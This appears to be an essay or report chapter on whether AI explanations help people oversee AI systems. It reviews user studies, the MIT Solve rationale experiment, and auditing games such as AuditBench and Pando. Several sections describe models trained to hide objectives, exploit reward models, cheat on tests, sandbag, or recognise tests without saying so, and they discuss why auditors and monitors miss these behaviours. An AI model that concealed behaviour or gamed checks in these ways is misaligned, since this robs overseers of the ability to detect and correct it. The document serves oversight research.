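Without explanations, the hypothetical reviewer accepted 12 wrong and 76 right answers, so her false trust was 12/88, or 13.6%. With explanations, she accepted 14 wrong and 78 right answers, which raised her false trust to 14/92, or 15.2%.

Both reasoning traces and explanations led people to accept more answers as right. Explanations that argued only for the answer produced much more false trust than the other conditions, and explanations that argued both for and against it produced the least. This is encouraging, but false trust is not the same as the catch rate. A reviewer who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, has no false trust, even if she has rejected dozens of right answers.

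### Explanations written by language models

A language model can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such arguments in a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that holds funding competitions for social ventures. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition, deciding whether each was good enough for the next round.

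The screeners used a list of criteria, some objective and some subjective. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: without AI, with recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with the same recommendations plus a written rationale. Lane and colleagues note that the rationales don't reveal how the model works, because the model generates their text the same way it generates the recommendations.

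With either kind of AI support, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed the AI on objective criteria, but on subjective criteria they followed it 12 points more often. This is roughly what one would expect if the effect depends on whether screeners can check the rationale. They can compare a claim about an objective criterion with the application, but no passage in the application can prove that an idea is good enough.

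Experts responded to the rationales in much the same way as everyone else. However, Lane and colleagues counted employees, sponsors and reviewers of MIT Solve as experts, so the experts probably knew the competition well but not necessarily the medicine.

Following advice more often helps if the advice is good, so the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with an independent expert benchmark, according to the abstract of their November 2026 talk in a TECHNIS webinar series. Recommendations alone improved the decisions. Wright (2026) reports in the trade press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that adding rationales made screeners more compliant, but their decisions were no longer better than those of people working alone. Screeners with rationales were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, including when the experts thought the idea should have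 advanced.

The rationales also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly overrules the AI. The researchers, quoted by Wright, say the rationales work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, reported that screeners with either kind of AI support did better than screeners without AI. In both accounts, rationales raised compliance without improving on the bare recommendations, so that finding is better supported than the claim that rationales cancelled all the benefit of AI. An "error" here means a disagreement with the expert panel, and on matters of opinion, another panel might have sided with some of the screeners.

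Some screeners seem to have used the rationales to check the AI. Lane and colleagues recorded screeners' mouse movements. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation overruled it more often, especially when it came with a rationale. But people who already doubt a recommendation have more reason to click on it, so the clicking may not have caused the overruling.

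A smaller dispute shows how easily such findings can be overstated. Ruth Cohen and colleagues reported in 2026 that people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. They called this a "persuasion paradox". According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they revised the paper in August, dropped the phrase and reported that the differences among the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no kind of support works best for every task. The gap is still large enough to be worrying, and the result is close enough to significance to justify repeating the experiment with more people.

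Medicine may have the same problem. DHInsights (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images, sometimes with explanations written by a language model. In some situations, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction appeared to do more harm than good.

Incorrect explanations can do harm even when the AI's advice is right. In *Don't be Fooled*, 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. Some had no help, some got the AI's advice alone, and others got advice with either correct or incorrect explanations. People who got incorrect explanations with correct advice did worse both while working with the AI and when they later classified buildings alone. Their accounts of how to tell the styles apart showed that they had picked up bad reasoning.

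A catch rate would not measure this harm, because there was no wrong answer to catch. But the harm could lower the catch rate later. *Don't be Fooled* also describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues, which found that incorrect explanations about birds can deceive people who know nothing about them. Someone who has learned the wrong signs of an architectural style from one explanation has become a little more like those people, and she will use the same signs to judge the AI's next answer.

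## Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers

People in the user studies often knew enough to spot the AI's mistakes without an explanation. They could recognise a dump truck or a barn, and the clinicians knew that pneumonia affects the lungs. Since explanations added so little for people with this knowledge, they would probably add even less when the AI knows far more than its overseer. This is an extrapolation, and overseers of advanced AI may have better tools and much more training than the study participants had.

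### Why oversight could get harder

Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions herself and rejects the AI's answer whenever it differs from hers. If she is right 90% of the time, regardless of whether the AI is right, she catches 90% of its mistakes and rejects 10% of its right answers, which gives a d′ of 2.56. If harder questions lower her accuracy to 70%, her d′ falls to 1.05. It is 0.25 at 55% accuracy and 0 at 50%, where she does no better than chance at telling the AI's mistakes from its right answers.

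Even this is probably too optimistic. As an AI improves, more of its remaining mistakes are on hard questions, which the overseer is likely to get wrong too. To help her catch these mistakes, an explanation would have to teach her enough to answer the question, or give her something she can check without knowing the answer.

Checking also takes more time. Suppose an AI delivers large pieces of software that each take eight hours to check, and 1% of them are wrong. Checking is then worthwhile only if a mistake would create more than 800 hours of work. People will still check the software for a nuclear plant, but they will sensibly accept a lot of other work without reading it.

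A more capable system may also write a persuasive account of its own wrong answers. The explanation of the husky classifier came from LIME, a separate method, whereas a language model writes its own rationale. GPT-4's rationales already made the MIT Solve screeners follow its advice more often on criteria they couldn't check. Developers who train a model on ratings from people who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will reward whatever convinces those people. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

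### Why the user studies may be too pessimistic

Most participants in the user studies were lay people who used an unfamiliar system for a single session, often with explanation methods from the 2010s. A professional investigator might spend days on one model, with help from other AI systems. Training seems to matter, since the StarCraft players who learned to work around their helper's faults had an hour of guided practice with the explanations.

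Greater capability can also make an answer easier to check. A system that is good enough at mathematics can write its proof in a formal language, and a small program can then verify every step. The reader doesn't need to be able to find or even follow the proof, though she still has to make sure that it proves the statement she cares about. This is similar to the maze example, but with a much harder problem. However, nobody knows how to write a formal proof that a business plan is sound or that a summary leaves out nothing important.

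So the studies leave open how well investigators would do with training and good tools. Researchers have begun to test this with auditing experiments, in which they train a behavior into a language model and see whether an investigator can find it.

### Looking for a hidden behavior

The best-known experiment of this kind is the auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

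This is a much better result than most of the user studies produced, but it is unclear how much explanations contributed to it. The three successful teams had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. A team that finds the objective by searching the training data doesn't need an explanation of how the model reaches its answers. And with only four teams, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

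A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They took an existing model, Llama 3.3 70B, and gave it one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety. For each behavior they made four versions, which gives 56 models:

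1. They taught the behavior either with transcripts of conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it.
2. They then trained the model not to confess, with either a milder or a stricter method. The stricter method explicitly penalises confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It worked until it had written about 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

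Some of the tools only change how the investigator questions the model. The investigator can force the model to begin its reply with certain words, have it write the user's next message instead of its own, or have it continue raw text. Other tools use the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, breaks that activity into thousands of labeled features, while steering changes the activity to make the model behave differently.

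| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of questioning, used by the investigator alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
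| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that worked best gave the investigator a large and varied sample of the model's writing rather than an explanation, and the investigator drew its own conclusions. The gains from these tools were mostly limited to models that had learned their behavior from documents. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs on those models, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained with transcripts. A model trained on documents about its own behavior may simply produce similar text when it has to continue a passage.

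Tools that use the model's internals helped in one of the easier cases, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the milder method of discouraging confession. With the stricter method, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Models trained with transcripts and the stricter method were the hardest to audit, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on them.

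### When the evidence is there and the investigator misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well on their own often failed to help the investigator, a problem the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap. This was partly because the investigator used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. When it could force the beginning of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

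Some tools also distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported bad behavior they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them. It found concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat but only 37 of 64 with the summaries. The summaries did help it find some behaviors it usually missed. A radiologist or loan officer who reads an explanation instead of looking at the case again has the same problem.

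In the most interesting failures, the investigator saw good evidence but didn't know what to make of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the investigator asked some generic questions about puzzles and coding and moved on. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model's growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, and the investigator mistook it for flattery.

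This resembles the earlier finding that saliency maps don't expose a false cue nobody has thought of. Once someone suspects that a model cheats on tests, they can easily check whether a feature about programming contests fits that theory, but the tool doesn't come up with the theory for them, which is the harder step.

In one exception, a tool that reads a model's internals clearly helped. The model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. In the easier version trained with documents, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features about regulation and criticism of government led the investigator to ask the right questions. Two of the questioning tools with a helper model did even better, each succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

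All of these success rates call for some caution. An investigator with ten guesses can list many common faults and hope one is right, but an organisation that has to act on the result can't treat ten guesses as one finding. Every target also had a hidden behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behavior in a model that had none. The Space Invaders study has the same limitation.

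A bigger limitation for the question of more capable systems is that the overseer in this experiment was more capable than the system it oversaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer and generally stronger than Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than a behavior that emerges gradually. Investigators failed about two times in five with the best tool under these conditions, so there isn't much reason to expect better results when the target is stronger than the overseer.

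In an auditing game run by another group, models were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Auditors who could only question the models could not identify the sandbagging ones. This is worrying because a system that can hide its abilities may seem to need less oversight than it does.

### Asking the model or looking inside it

An investigator may succeed with a new tool only because it led her to ask better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate this effect from the value of the information the tool provides. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each case listed ten facts, and a rule used between one and four of them. In one scenario, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might be that it does so when oversight is low,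 logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

The researchers also controlled how the models explained their decisions to an investigator. A third of the models learned to give truthful explanations, another third learned to give confident but false ones that cited only irrelevant facts, and the rest learned no explanations.

The investigator, GPT-5.1, received ten cases with the hidden-rule model's decisions and, usually, one tool's output on those cases. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the results matched the hidden-rule model's decisions, with margins of error of about 2 points.

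| What the investigator saw besides the ten decisions | Models with true explanations | Models with no training in explanation | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
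| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any method of examining its internals, but an investigator usually doesn't know whether they are true. When the explanations were false or missing, only the gradient and relevance patching helped. The gradient is the simple calculation that passed the randomisation tests for saliency maps, and relevance patching is a refinement of it. The other methods did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues describe them as staying within about one point of the investigator with no tool, although circuit tracing scored as much as 2.3 points lower than that baseline.

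False explanations lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, while true ones raised it by about 9. The investigator could probably tell that some of the false explanations didn't fit the ten decisions it had seen. People shown a single answer can't make that check. The false explanations still misled it somewhat, since its rules cited the irrelevant facts more often than chance would predict (21.8% against 15.2%).

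*Pando* also gives a limit on what any tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D stands for the decisions the investigator has seen, V for the model's own explanation, W for the tool's output, X for a new case and Y for the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in the brackets, and I measures how much information the tool's output adds about the new decision, beyond what the investigator could already have worked out. If the output adds no information, the gain is zero, even if the output looks impressive.

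The lower bound is zero because an ideal investigator can always ignore a useless tool. Real investigators don't always do this, so a tool can make them perform worse. In *AuditBench*, steering towards honesty lowered the investigator's score by 13 points. Seeing the weights of a perfectly transparent model also made people worse at correcting its estimate for an apartment with three bathrooms.

To find out why most of the methods failed, Zhong and colleagues examined what determined the scores each method gave to the facts in a case. With relevance patching, about 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether the fact was part of the hidden rule. With the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate internal activity into words, about 47% depended on which fact it was and only 2% on whether the rule used it. The logit lens could detect that the model was representing the color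 of a car, but not whether color affected the decision. The attention map that highlighted the dump truck had much the same weakness.

A simple program with no access to the internals did better than most of the tools. It correctly assumed that the hidden rule was a decision tree and took a vote among all the trees that fitted the ten decisions. Its accuracy was between 76.3% and 78.5%. Knowing what form the fault takes therefore helped more than a sparse autoencoder, but in practice nobody tells auditors this.

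The gains from relevance patching were also much smaller for complicated rules. When rules used four facts, the investigator was right 60.8% of the time with relevance patching and 57.2% with no tool, where guessing would give about 50%. Relevance patching identified which facts mattered much better than the investigator could alone, but the investigator still couldn't reconstruct the exact rule. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator, and tested 78 variants, but gained only another point or two.

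The models had only 2 billion parameters and rules that fit in a sentence, and the investigator was far more capable than they were. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the failures more informative, since a method that fails on an easy case is unlikely to solve a hard one. That is mostly right, but a method that reads a model's concepts might be more useful on a large model with interesting concepts to read, so I would not conclude from this experiment that such methods fail in general.

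*ALMANACS* (2023), an older test of AI readers, had a similar outcome. Rachum and colleagues, who planned the repair benchmark for explanations, note that it had a language model predict another model's behavior with several kinds of explanation. None of them led to better predictions than no explanation. So inattentive Mechanical Turk workers can't account for all of the disappointing results in the user studies.

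### Critiques and debates

An overseer who can't judge an answer herself may be able to judge an argument about it, and a critique gives her less to check than an explanation does. With an explanation of a 50-step solution, she has to check all 50 steps to be sure the solution is right, but if a critic says that step 31 divides by zero, she only has to check that step. This only works if the critic finds the real mistakes and doesn't invent so many others that she stops listening.

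OpenAI researchers tested this with computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). Their critic model caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports, which lowered the false rejection rate.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This is a large effect, but the judges lacked information rather than ability, since most of them could presumably have answered the questions by reading the text. The debaters could also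 quote from the text, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could check some of the evidence.

The more recent *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing a critique with an explanation. People judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser that argued for one side. Debate improved accuracy by 10% over the single adviser. The improvement was larger for people with mainstream beliefs (15.2%) than for people skeptical of those beliefs (4.7%). The obstacle for these judges was their existing opinion, and it isn't clear that debate would also help someone who can't follow the subject.

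Google DeepMind researchers studied what kind of help people need to check facts in an AI's output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI assistant made people more accurate, but that they relied on it too much when they were shown its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only the search results and evidence it had found led to more appropriate trust. This fits the theory that an explanation helps to the extent that the reader can use it to check the answer.

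People have therefore done better after hearing both sides than after hearing one, and in the earlier experiment on false trust, explanations for and against an answer also misled people least. These results don't show that a critique alone works better than an explanation alone. A debate has twice as many arguments as a single adviser gives, and the judge also learns from it that the question is open, which might be enough to make her more careful. An experiment could separate these effects by giving people a critique of every answer, right or wrong, and counting how many right and wrong answers they reject.

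It is also unclear what happens as the debaters improve. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that the honest side gains more from greater ability. The experiments with people so far have used arguments short enough to read in a few minutes and questions whose answers were already known. A dispute about whether a million lines of code contain a hidden flaw might depend on a point that neither side can explain to the judge.

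### Turning internal activity into text

AI companies have meanwhile changed what they want from explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where it could measure whether its work helped. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks and now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

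Overseers of language models have relied heavily on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming a less dependable basis for oversight. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute also found that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for oversight in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

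Anthropic's main response is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how one such method works:

1. It takes the internal activity of a model at some point in a text, which is a long list of numbers.
2. A copy of the model, trained for the purpose, turns the numbers into a written description.
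3. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The idea is that a description must contain real information about the activity if a second copy of the model can rebuild the activity from it. This is a better safeguard than rationales offer, since nothing forces a rationale to match what happened inside the model. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The reconstruction could still be good if a description contained a false statement that the second copy had learned to ignore, or used a word in a sense that the two copies shared but a human reader didn't know.

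For this reason, they checked their case studies by independent methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. On an automated auditing benchmark, investigators with the method also did better than those without it, even when they couldn't see the data used to train the faulty model. This result is an exception to the poor record of such tools in *AuditBench* and *Pando*.

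Another exception uses a much simpler tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons, the basic units of the network, helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. The auditor compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, and the comparison revealed the fault, as it did in the Space Invaders study. A company can do this with its own models because it has the earlier versions, but an outside auditor may have only the finished one.

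Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The company also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, to find out what a model was responding to when it broke a rule. This may be the more promising use, because an investigator with several weeks for one serious incident has far more time per case than an analyst working through a queue.

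### The European oversight requirement

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, as adopted in 2024, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirement. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery, toys and lifts. Explanations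 could help overseers interpret an output, but the evidence suggests that they can't meet the requirement alone. They add very little to people's accuracy on average, sometimes increase overreliance, and don't give a loan officer the time or authority to overrule a system. To show that its overseers are effective, a provider could give them cases with known mistakes and count how many they catch. Article 14 doesn't specify a catch rate, so a provider might satisfy a regulator with a well-designed screen and a training course without ever measuring how many mistakes its overseers catch.
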